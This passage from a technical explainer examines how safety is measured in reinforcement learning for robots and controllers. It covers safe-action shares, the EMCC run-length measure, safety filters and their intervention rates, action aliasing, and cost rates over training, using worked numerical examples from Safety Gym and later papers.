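The same example shows why a share needs an episode length next to it. With a share of 99.99%, 90% of episodes were clean when each had 1,000 steps. An episode that lasts 100 seconds at 100 Hz has 10,000 steps, so if momentary collisions occur independently, (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 37%, of episodes are clean. At 10 Hz, the same collision rate gives a share of 99.9% over 1,000 steps, and (1 − 0.001)^1,000, again 37%, of episodes are clean. For momentary violations, a rate per unit of time is clearer. Here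 it is 36 collisions per hour at either frequency.

Thresholds in the monitoring program can also depend on the frequency. Huang and colleagues check their rules 20 times per second in both simulators and tolerate a forbidden contact for up to 20 frames, or one second. At 100 Hz, 20 frames would last a fifth of a second, and many more touches would count as violations. The program's verdicts agreed with a human reviewer's on all 100 audited cases at tolerances of up to 20 frames, but on only 75% at 40 frames. Varying six other thresholds over the ranges tested made no difference.

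Episode rates are less sensitive to frequency, but it can still affect them. If the program checks for collisions only when the controller acts, it can miss one that begins and ends between checks. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 cm between checks 0.05 seconds apart and 40 cm between checks 0.2 seconds apart, which is enough to clip a thin post undetected. Wang and colleagues use simulators in which the interval can vary from step to step. When they tested different intervals, agents stayed farther from their targets at longer ones, but the test did not cover violations.

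### Episodes that end early

In many simulators, a fall or collision ends the episode, so the unsafe steps that would have followed are not counted. For example, a robot might run ten episodes of 1,000 steps and, in one of them, fall at step 101 and stay on the floor, which counts as unsafe. If that episode continues to the end, 900 of the 10,000 steps are unsafe and the share of safe actions is 91%. If the fall ends the episode, only one of 9,101 steps is unsafe and the share is 99.99%. The episode violation rate is 10% in both cases.

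Ending an episode at its first violation also makes the cost limit ineffective. If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the episode's total cost is at most 1, so even a controller that falls in every episode meets a limit of 25.

Tasks in the same benchmark can differ in whether unsafe behaviour ends an episode. In *CAPSULE* (2026), it often ended episodes early for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. For HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, the episode continued after the robot toppled or broke the speed limit. Violation counts for the two robots are therefore not comparable.

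In simulation, evaluation episodes can continue after a violation. Singh and colleagues trained some controllers with a rule that ended the episode at the first violation, and others with a rule that ended it at the fourth. They then tested all of them in a version of the game where violations carried no penalty and did not end the episode. They also avoided the game's built-in achievement flags, which register only the first kill of each type of creature per episode and would have made the worst controllers look better than they were. On a real machine, a crash may end the run, and then the episode violation rate is more informative than the share of safe actions.

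### The longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure how unsafe steps cluster during training. They argue that a long stay in a forbidden region is more harmful than a few brief entries, and that the controller learns more about where the boundary lies from brief entries. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost, one with up to 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with up to 3.

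The calculation works on batches, where a batch is the set of episodes that the algorithm collects between two updates of its policy. For an episode τ, let d(τ) be the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and l(τ) its total length. Then, for a batch D,

MCC(D) = the largest d(τ) / l(τ) among the episodes in D

EMCC = the average of MCC(D) over batches

In practice there are five steps:

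1. Choose a part of training. The paper uses thirds, so that later improvement can't hide what happened early on.
2. For each episode in that part, divide the longest unsafe run by the episode's length.
3. Keep the largest result in each batch.
4. Discard all but the highest of these batch values. The paper keeps the top tenth, which makes the result a tail average.
5. Average the values that remain.

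For example, a batch of three 50-step episodes with longest runs of 0, 3 and 8 has an MCC of 8/50 = 0.16. If a third of training has 20 batches, and the two highest MCCs are 0.6 and 0.4, the EMCC for that third is 0.5.

The tests covered seven tasks with three seeds each. Four were levels of Circle2D, which the authors designed for the purpose. There, a point earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden region, and episodes last at most 50 steps. The other three were PointGoal, the hopping robot, and PointCircle, all from the Safety-Gymnasium suite. Training took one million steps on Circle2D and ten million on the rest. The ranking by EMCC sometimes departed from the ranking by cost rate:

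| Task and algorithm | Episodes per batch | Cost rate | EMCC by third of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, CPO | 10 | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| PointCircle, TRPO-Lag | 20 | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| PointCircle, SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |
| PointCircle, WCSAC | 1 | 0.18 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. On PointCircle, SAC-Lag had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag but a lower EMCC in every third.

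The comparison between TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag is less convincing than it looks because the batches differ in size, and the largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes contain an unsafe run that covers half the episode, and the rest have no unsafe steps. With one episode per batch, 5% of batches score 0.5, so the top tenth averages 0.25. With 20 episodes per batch, about 64% of batches score 0.5, so the top tenth averages 0.5, which doubles the EMCC for the same policy.

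Two of the disagreements hold despite this objection. On Circle2D, CPO had larger batches than WCSAC and still scored lower. On PointCircle, SAC-Lag and WCSAC both used single episodes, but their order by EMCC is the reverse of their order by cost rate. The algorithms are old, but the disagreement comes from how the measures are calculated and could occur with any algorithm.

Eckel and colleagues also say that EMCC corrects for early termination, because it divides by the episode's length. In the first third of training on the hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76, so they conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage. Dividing by length is sensible here, but TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB collected one, and that difference alone could produce a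 gap this large.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that a controller is safe. The finished SAC-Lag policies on PointCircle had a cost of 182 per episode, against a limit of 25. On levels 1 to 3 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag had the lowest or joint-lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to take a short path straight through the forbidden region. Its finished policy on level 2 had 9 unsafe steps per episode, above the limit of 5. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give 0.18, which is exactly its EMCC in the last two thirds of training. The paper recognises this case and recommends reading EMCC together with the cost per episode. If both are steady and the cost is above the limit, the controller has probably settled on an unsafe policy.

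The measure is also sensitive to brief interruptions, which the paper does not address. A single safe step in the middle of a run of 20 unsafe ones cuts the longest run roughly in half, even if the robot left the forbidden zone only for an instant. A short grace period, like the ones in *SafeManip* for flickering contact signals, would join the two halves.

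## Whose action is counted when a safety filter intervenes

When a controller has a safety filter, each step has a proposed action, which the policy chose, and an executed action, which the machine carried out. The share of safe actions can refer to either. A policy might propose something unsafe at every third step, yet almost 100% of the executed actions could be safe because the filter corrects the unsafe proposals. The zero violations that Dalal and colleagues reported for their filter describe executed actions.

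### How a filter changes an action

Before the machine moves, the filter tests whether the proposed action is safe in the current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on filters with a safety guarantee and sorts them into replacement, projection and masking.

The braking car, at 20 m/s and 42 m from the wall, illustrates all three. Every half second it now chooses how hard to brake, from 0 to 5 m/s². It must brake at 3.95 m/s² or more in this step to still be able to stop before the wall, so the safe actions range from 3.95 to 5 m/s². The policy proposes 0, which would keep the car at its current speed.

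With replacement, the filter discards the 0 and executes a safe action instead. It can draw one at random from the safe range or call a fallback controller, which here would brake at the full 5 m/s². In complex situations there may be no time to compute the whole safe range, so the fallback is the only option.

With projection, the filter executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here 3.95. In general it solves an optimisation problem. If a is the proposed action and ã is the action to be executed,

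minimise ½‖ã − a‖² over all possible ã

subject to g(s, ã) ≤ 0

The function g is zero or negative for the actions that the filter accepts in state s. For the car in this step, g = 3.95 − ã. If the proposed action meets the constraint, the smallest distance is zero and the filter does not change it. The constraint can come from a barrier function or from a prediction. With a prediction, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a region where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely.

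Masking restricts the choice before the policy makes it. If there is a finite list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability of a = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all accepted actions b)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in state s, and φ(s, a) is 1 if the filter accepts a and 0 otherwise. If a policy would accelerate with probability 50%, brake with 30% and swerve with 20%, and accelerating is unsafe, the filter raises braking to 60% and swerving to 40%. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed scaling the whole range of commands to fit the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, the filter halves every command. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it cannot be used for the car.

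The choice of method affects which actions are safe in later steps. After braking at 3.95 m/s², the car has exactly enough distance to stop, so only full braking is safe in the next step. If the fallback had braked at 5 m/s², any braking of at least 3.79 m/s² would have been safe in the next step. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection often left a very small set of safe actions after a few unsafe proposals in a row.

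### Three rates

A filtered controller has a safe share of proposed actions, a safe share of executed actions, and an intervention rate, which is the fraction of steps on which the filter changes the action. To see how they are related, let

- q be the share of proposals that are unsafe,
- m be the fraction of unsafe proposals that the filter misses,
- e be the fraction of the remaining unsafe proposals for which the filter's replacement is also unsafe, and
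- f be the fraction of safe proposals that the filter rejects by mistake.

Suppose also that the filter always answers such a false alarm with another safe action. Every step then belongs to one of four cases:

| Proposal | Filter | Share of all steps | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | lets it pass | qm | unsafe |
| unsafe | changes it | q(1 − m) | unsafe in a fraction e of cases |
| safe | changes it | (1 − q)f | safe |
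| safe | lets it pass | (1 − q)(1 − f) | safe |

Adding up the unsafe executed actions, and separately the steps with a change, gives

executed unsafe share = qm + q(1 − m)e = q(m + (1 − m)e)

intervention rate = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

For example, let q = 30%, m = 1%, e = 0 and f = 5%. Of 1,000 proposals, 300 are unsafe. The filter misses 3 of them and corrects 297. It also changes 35 of the 700 safe ones. The unsafe share of executed actions is therefore 0.3%, and the intervention rate is 33.2%. The controller's safe share is 70% if we count its proposals and 99.7% if we count the executed actions.

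A poor fallback can easily cause more unsafe actions than a poor test lets through. If 2% of the replacements in this example were unsafe, they would add about 6 unsafe actions per 1,000 steps to the 3 that the filter missed, and the unsafe share of executed actions would triple to 0.9%.

The intervention rate is not a substitute for the unsafe share of proposals. Solving the second formula for q gives

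q = (intervention rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

An intervention rate of 33.2% means that 30% of proposals are unsafe if f = 5%, but only 16.7% if f = 20%. A cautious filter can therefore make a policy look less safe than it is.

False alarms are common in filters with guarantees. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) explains that these filters often rely on reachable sets, and that they reject some safe actions because those sets are overestimated. For the filters that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed, m and e are zero if the assumptions hold, but f can be well above zero. If f is too high, the controller is left with only trivial actions, such as staying stopped at the side of the road indefinitely.

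Measuring q also requires a rule or a prediction to label proposals, because when the filter changes an action, nobody can observe what the original proposal would have led to. A collision count is enough for executed actions. The labelled proposals also come only from states that the filter allowed the machine to reach, so q can differ from the unsafe share that the same policy would have without a filter. This difference matters if someone removes the filter after training.

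The executed share is the right number for assessing damage to the machine or its surroundings. The proposed share describes what the policy has learned, while the executed share also reflects knowledge that the designer built into the filter. Proposed actions can matter after training too. Walter and colleagues point out that a policy trained without a filter may come to rely on unsafe actions. If a filter later blocks those actions, the policy can perform poorly or fail, because it never learned a safe alternative.

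### Comparing filters during training

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady in a vertical plane. They used the learning algorithms TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO, the last in both a discrete and a continuous version. They ran each configuration with ten seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. These algorithms date from 2013 to 2018, so the rewards are mostly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because all three methods used the same set of safe states, so none benefited from a better safety test.

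The filter accepted an action only if every state that could follow it was in a set of states, all of which were recoverable under any disturbance within fixed bounds. In the main comparison, the filter replaced each rejected action with a randomly drawn safe action.

Without a filter, the learners broke the safety constraint during training, even after their performance had levelled off. With any of the filters, there were no violations. The share of executed actions that were safe was therefore 100% for every method and did not distinguish them, but the reward and the intervention rate differed. Averaged over the five algorithms on the quadrotor, replacement had the highest reward and intervened much less during training than projection. More generally, a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward.

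The intervention rate for masking is not comparable with the rates for replacement and projection, which were measured as the share of steps in an episode on which the filter altered the action. Continuous masking rescales every command whenever the safe range is smaller than the full range, so by that definition it would intervene almost all the time. Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the average size of the safe set over an episode with its size at the point where the system is at rest. As they write it, this ratio rises when the policy has more freedom, so it moves in the opposite direction to an ordinary intervention rate.

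### Which action the policy learns from

When the filter changes an action, the designer also has to decide what to tell the learner. Krasowski and colleagues tested four kinds of training record:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | reward for the executed action |
| Penalty | proposed | the same reward minus a penalty for the intervention |
| Safe action | executed | reward for the executed action |
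| Both | one record of each | as in the penalty and safe-action records |

On the quadrotor, the penalty record led to the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate with both replacement and projection. Its average reward even exceeded that of the unfiltered learners. A constant penalty was enough. With naive records, projection did much worse than replacement.

Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is often one the policy would hardly ever have chosen. This is a particular problem for PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which is designed for training data from the current policy. They recommend the penalty record where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy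 didn't choose.

The choice of which action to record during training can affect how often the finished policy needs the filter, which the share of safe executed actions does not show. In 30 test episodes on the pendulum, discrete PPO with projection needed the filter on an average of 28% of steps when trained on executed actions, and on none when trained with a penalty. There were no violations in either case. The standard deviation of the 28% was 42 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that mean, so the filter must have intervened on almost no steps in some episodes and on almost every step in others.

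Both systems are small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the quadrotor, and in both the goal is to stay near a safe resting point. The methods could well rank differently on a task where the most rewarding actions are close to unsafe ones.

### Action aliasing

Projection can turn different proposed actions into the same executed action, which helps to explain these results. For the car, the proposals 0, 1, 2 and 3 all lead to braking at 3.95 m/s². The next state and the reward are also the same, so the learner cannot tell that 3 was nearly right and 0 was far off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and analyses its effect on learning.

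With several control variables, aliasing affects some directions and not others. Suppose a robot has two motors, and each command is safe between −1 and 1. The filter changes both (3, 0.5) and (5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), so small changes to the first command have no effect on the action, but small changes to the second do. At a corner, small changes to either command have no effect. For example, (3, 2) and (1.5, 4) both become (1, 1). In general, the filter maps all proposals on a line extending outward from a boundary point, at right angles to the boundary, to the same action. At a corner, it maps a whole wedge of proposals to the same action.

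How this affects the learner depends on whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first arrangement, the learning algorithm takes no account of the filter. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each proposed action, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases this estimate. Because aliased proposals have the same true value, an accurate critic's estimate is flat across them and gives no gradient back towards the safe set. An inaccurate critic's estimate may still slope there, so errors in the critic can reduce the problem.

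In the second arrangement, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the learner uses the chain rule to work out how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the aliased directions this derivative is exactly zero. For the robot with two motors, the matrix of derivatives at the proposal (3, 0.5) is

∂(executed) / ∂(proposed) = [0 0; 0 1]

and at a corner every entry is zero. A poor critic can't compensate for this, because the zeros come from the projection itself.

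Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. They also prove that for some algorithms with randomised policies, including A2C, every training update is the same too. For algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, the two arrangements can produce different policies. The experiments used A2C (2016) and TD3 (2018) on four tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot that navigates around obstacles, and a building's heat pump and battery. Each setting had seven training runs, each tested on ten seeds.

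With TD3 and no countermeasure, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better returns on three of the four tasks. On the quadrotor, for instance, the average return was −49.4 (closer to zero is better), compared with −66.3 when the filter was treated as part of the policy, where several runs failed to converge. On the pendulum, the two approaches nearly tied. These results fit the theory, although two algorithms are a weak test of it.

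The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w‖a − ã‖²

where a is again the proposed action, ã the executed one, and w a weight. With w = 1, the car's proposal of 0 would incur a penalty of 15.6 and the proposal of 3 a penalty of 0.9, so the learner can tell them apart. A constant penalty would only separate safe proposals from unsafe ones. The following results show how the proportional penalty can turn out when the filter is part of the environment:

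| Task and algorithm | w | Interventions per test episode, without → with penalty | Return, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 0.5 | 170.0 → 0.5 | −177.1 → −24.6 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 2 | 194.2 → 45.9 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Building, TD3 | 1 | 17.2 → 0.0 | −16.1 → −23.1 |
| Navigation, A2C | 1 | 56.9 → 100.0 | −19.5 → −50.2 |

The executed safe share is 100% by construction in all of these cases. On the pendulum and the quadrotor, the penalty greatly reduced the need for the filter and improved the return. In the building it eliminated interventions, but the average return was lower, though individual results varied a lot. On the navigation task, interventions rose and the return fell. The filter intervened exactly 100 times in every test episode, which suggests that it was active on every step. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal in this task, so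 the most useful actions are often unsafe. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of weighing safety against progress, and to A2C having already done well without a penalty. That may explain the lower return, but it is less clear why interventions increased.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing derivatives. One existing solution adds the squared correction to the quantity that the policy minimises, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties, which can draw proposals into the interior. For TD3, at least one of these two versions always matched or outperformed the penalised filter in the environment. But computing the derivatives made training with the filter in the policy take about 3 to 12 times as long.

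### What a guarantee of 100% depends on

A filter can keep the executed safe share at 100% if every action it accepts leads only to states in which it can accept another action. If the machine starts in such a state, a safe action will be available at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues list the practical requirements. The filter's model must cover everything the real machine can do that is relevant to safety, disturbances must stay within the assumed bounds, and the sensors must report the state to within a known error. The filter must also always have a safe action ready to execute.

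Suppose the car's brakes are worn and manage only 4.8 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs 41.7 m to stop, so from 42 m away it would stop 33 cm short of the wall if it braked fully from the start. But the policy proposes holding speed, and the filter, which still assumes 5 m/s², projects this to braking at 3.95 m/s². After that step the car has 32.5 m left and needs 33.8 m to stop. Half a second later the projection has no solution, and the car hits the wall at about 3.6 m/s even though it brakes as hard as it can. Projection leaves no margin for an error in the model because it picks an action on the boundary of what the model allows.

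A wrong model can raise both m and e, because the filter accepts proposals it should reject and its replacements may be unsafe too. These errors also tend to occur together, since worn brakes affect every emergency stop rather than a random 1% of them.

Disturbance bounds can fail in the same way. In the quadrotor benchmark, the simulator drew disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1 in each direction, and the filter assumed the same limits. The lack of violations therefore confirms that the filter worked as designed, but does not show how it would handle a gust of 0.2. Engineers can compare a model with recordings of the real machine and widen its bounds to cover everything recorded. The guarantee then extends to conditions like those in the recordings, which may not include a rare gust.

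The fallback matters because projection can fail even if the model is correct. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the filter had to reuse an earlier one or switch to a fallback controller. Predictive filters usually fall back on the rest of the action sequence from the previous step, which they have already checked. Without a fallback, the safety guarantee does not hold on the steps where the machine is closest to danger.

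A safety guarantee may hold without ruling out every collision, because designers often weaken the requirement to "legal" safety. Under this requirement, an unavoidable collision that somebody else causes does not count against the controller. A self-driving car could therefore be in accidents even though 100% of its executed actions count as safe.

A log can also miss a failure if its safety labels come from the filter's own model. In the worn-brakes example, the log would list braking at 3.95 m/s² as safe, although it made the crash unavoidable. Finding the error takes a measurement that doesn't depend on the model, such as the car's actual stopping distance or a count of collisions.

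## The rate over the whole of training

Most learning methods have no guaranteed safety filter, so their controllers act unsafely many times before they improve. Researchers usually summarise this with the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, as Ray and colleagues did in their 2019 Safety Gym paper.

Before that, some researchers had compared methods by looking at plots of cost over time and preferring the methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Ray and colleagues wanted a number instead, and they describe the cost rate as a measure of regret. In learning theory, regret is what a learner loses because it doesn't yet know how best to behave. The cost rate has to cover everything the controller did during training, so separate test episodes can't replace it, since they would miss any crashes that happened between tests.

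They chose a rate over a total because a rate allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They also counted all costs, not just those above the cost limit, because equal sums of costs usually mean equal amounts of risk. This slightly conflicts with their argument for a cost limit, under which a cost within the limit needs no further reduction.

The cost rate is also easy to compare with the limit. If episodes have T steps on average, the average training episode met a limit of d when

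cost rate × T ≤ d

In the Safety Gym experiments, d was 25 and every episode had 1,000 steps, so the highest acceptable rate was 0.025. Over ten million steps, that rate allows 250,000 unsafe steps. A robot that acts 20 times per second would take almost six days to complete that many steps and, at the highest acceptable rate, would spend about three and a half hours of them in violation.

### The Safety Gym experiment

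Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms in 18 simulated environments, with three seeds in each. The environments combined three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. The robots were Point, which can turn and drive; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. They had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, they also had to avoid marked zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changed at the start of every episode. The cost of a step was 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. Point and Car trained for ten million steps and Doggo for 100 million.

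Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, maximize only the reward. Their Lagrangian versions subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and the weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At each update, CPO calculates the best small change to the policy that should keep the expected cost within the limit.

All results are relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 by definition. The violation score is the amount by which the cost per episode exceeded 25 at the end of training, divided by the same amount for PPO. The cost rate covers the whole of training.

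| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

These algorithms date from 2015 to 2019, and Ray and colleagues tuned them by hand and warned that better settings might exist. The ranking is therefore only of historical interest. CPO did worse than the simpler Lagrangian methods, which was surprising at the time, and Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in CPO's approximations.

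The cost rates in the table are relative to PPO's, so PPO-Lagrangian's 0.245 does not mean that 24.5% of its steps were unsafe. If PPO had 100 unsafe steps per episode in some environment, a learner that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 would score 0 for violation and 0.25 for cost rate. The Lagrangian scores are therefore consistent with learners that spent much of their training near the limit.

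The baseline also changes with the environment. PPO-Lagrangian had a relative cost rate of 0.299 in the environments with fewer hazards and 0.19 in those with more. It probably wasn't safer in the environments with more hazards. PPO's costs were much higher there, so the fixed limit of 25 was a smaller fraction of them.

A method's cost rate during training is not very informative without its return, because a low cost rate can also come from doing very little. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a relative cost rate of 0.218 but a relative return of 0.0. Plain PPO learned to walk and complete tasks with the same robot, so the robot itself was not the obstacle.

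### How long runs dilute early harm

Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can "average away" bad behaviour early in training. Suppose a controller acts unsafely on 20% of its first million steps and on 1% of all later ones:

| Steps so far | Unsafe steps so far | Cost rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% |
| 2 million | 210,000 | 10.5% |
| 5 million | 240,000 | 4.8% |
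| 10 million | 290,000 | 2.9% |
| 20 million | 390,000 | 1.95% |

Between 2 and 10 million steps, the total rises from 210,000 to 290,000, but the rate falls from 10.5% to 2.9%. After N steps, with N of at least a million, the rate is

0.01 + 190,000 / N

The second term is the effect of the bad start, and it shrinks towards zero however bad the start was. After about 12.7 million steps, the rate drops below 0.025 and the run passes the test that its average episode is within the limit, although the controller has done nothing to undo the first million steps.

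If each unsafe step harms the operator, the operator is worse off after 10 million steps than after 2 million. When the running total of unsafe steps is plotted against the number of steps, the height of the curve shows the harm so far and the slope shows the current rate of unsafe steps.

### Totals, excesses and signed sums

The other weakness Ray and colleagues mention is that the cost rate doesn't reflect oscillation. A run whose cost per episode swings widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost per episode is constant, although the unstable run is less desirable.

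Such swings are a typical problem of Lagrangian methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain them by the way the penalty weight changes. Let C(k) be the average cost per episode at update k, and let α set how fast the weight λ reacts. The standard rule is

λ(k + 1) = λ(k) + α (C(k) − d)

with the condition that λ can't fall below zero. Apart from this floor, the weight is a running sum of how far the cost was above or below the limit. It becomes large only after the cost has been too high for a while, and it stays large for some time after the cost has come down. The policy becomes too cautious, the weight slowly falls, and the cost rises again.

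The same quantities can be added up in several ways to score a training run of K epochs, where an epoch is the training between two consecutive policy updates.

total cost = C(1) + C(2) + … + C(K)

signed sum = [C(1) − d] + … + [C(K) − d]

excess = max(0, C(1) − d) + … + max(0, C(K) − d)

unsafe fraction = (number of epochs with C(k) > d) / K

(For a count of actual unsafe steps, one multiplies the total by the number of episodes per epoch.)

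The total cost includes all unsafe behaviour, and it never falls as training continues. In the signed sum, earlier cautious epochs can offset a later dangerous one. The excess does not allow this, but it leaves out all cost up to the limit. A run with 24 unsafe steps in every episode has 240,000 unsafe steps after ten million steps and an excess of zero. The unsafe fraction measures how often the cost was above the limit but not by how much.

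One can also measure the time to recover, which is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. The following four runs each have ten epochs of equal length, with 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25:

| Cost per episode | Excess | Unsafe fraction | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0 | 0% | – |
| 85 for two epochs, then 10 | 120 | 20% | 2 epochs |
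| 50 and 0 in turn | 125 | 50% | 1 epoch |
| 27 for nine epochs, then 7 | 18 | 90% | 9 epochs |

All four runs have a total of 250, a cost rate of 2.5% and a signed sum of zero. The run at 27 was never more than 2 above the limit, but it has the worst unsafe fraction and recovery time. The run that started at 85 does much better on both measures, although its worst epochs were by far the most dangerous of any run.

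The signed sum is zero in all four runs because it contains the same information as comparing the cost rate with the limit. For episodes of equal length, the cost rate times T is at most d exactly when the signed sum is at most zero. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to measures that count only the excess, but their test for whether a run met its limit lets safe periods offset unsafe ones.

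### Violations in recent training runs

Zhang and colleagues applied several of these measures to individual training episodes. They compared the standard Lagrangian rule with two others. PID also reacts to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Their own method, ADRC, estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the penalty and corrects for this. The results with PPO, averaged over five seeds and with a limit of 25, were:

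| Task | Rule | Episodes over the limit | Mean excess | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | standard | 89.8% | 59.8 | 84.1 |
| | PID | 85.1% | 45.3 | 69.0 |
| | ADRC | 50.2% | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | standard | 46.7% | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| | PID | 52.8% | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| | ADRC | 21.4% | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | standard | 80.9% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
| | PID | 72.3% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| | ADRC | 47.1% | 12.3 | 30.1 |
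| RacecarPush | standard | 57.9% | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| | PID | 70.8% | 28.2 | 49.7 |
| | ADRC | 47.3% | 12.5 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the lowest value in every column on every task, so the choice of measure doesn't affect which method wins. But its mean cost over training was still above the limit on three of the four tasks. The ranking of the other two rules does depend on the measure on CarCircle, where PID went over the limit more often than the standard rule but had a lower mean excess and mean cost. The results varied so much between seeds that this difference in ranking could be due to chance.

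ADRC's result on CarCircle shows how much low-cost episodes can offset violations in an average. Its mean cost was 18.9, well within the limit of 25, although about one episode in five exceeded the limit. The paper defines the mean excess as an average over the violating episodes only, but its numbers fit an average over all episodes. For TD3 with the standard rule on RacecarGoal, the mean cost was 42.57, so the excess averaged over all episodes must be at least 17.57. The reported excess is 19.93. If that applied only to the 75.26% of episodes that violated the limit, the average over all episodes would be 15.0, which is too low. If the reported excess is instead an average over all episodes, ADRC's violating episodes on CarCircle were on average about 36 above the limit, and the remaining episodes were about 18 below it.

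ADRC also enforces the limit gradually, lowering the target from the policy's current cost to 25. The reported tests suggest that lowering it slowly reduces unsafe behaviour during training. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the slowest of five schedules had 34.4% of episodes over the limit and a mean cost of 22.5, compared with 62.8% and 34.0 for the fastest. The paper gives no spread between seeds for this comparison, and the results for the three schedules in between did not rise steadily with speed. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that forcing the policy to change suddenly makes the cost overshoot and swing, is still plausible.

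### Unsafe epochs and time to recover

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) focuses on how learners behave after exceeding the limit. Its method is also Lagrangian, but it adds a correction while the cost is too high. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the policy, so that the learner takes careful steps where an ordinary one would overshoot.

They report the fraction of unsafe epochs, which they call violation frequency, and the mean time to recover, which they call time to safety. They also divide the return after a recovery by the return before it, since a robot could get back within the limit just by giving up on its task. Each training run had ten million steps in 500 epochs, and they used five seeds. These are some of their results for CSPO, PPO-Lagrangian and an older method called CUP:

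| Task | Method | Unsafe epochs | Mean time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CSPO | 66 | 3.1 epochs |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 112 | 7.1 epochs |
| PointButton | CSPO | 104 | 3.7 epochs |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 83 | 5.1 epochs |
| Ant | CSPO | 123 | 5.2 epochs |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 122 | 14.0 epochs |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 101 | 4.9 epochs |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 140 | 9.7 epochs |
| | CUP | 36 | 6.3 epochs |

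(The paper lists a "number of violations". These must be unsafe epochs, because for some methods that many separate violations of the reported length would not fit into the run.)

On PointGoal, CSPO recovered faster and had fewer unsafe epochs. On Ant, it recovered almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but had just as many unsafe epochs. Dividing unsafe epochs by recovery time gives roughly 24 violations of 5 epochs each for CSPO and 9 of 14 epochs each for PPO-Lagrangian, so CSPO had shorter violations but more of them. On PointButton, CSPO recovered faster but had more unsafe epochs, although the difference in unsafe epochs is within the variation between seeds. On Humanoid, CUP recovered more slowly than CSPO but had about a third as many unsafe epochs.

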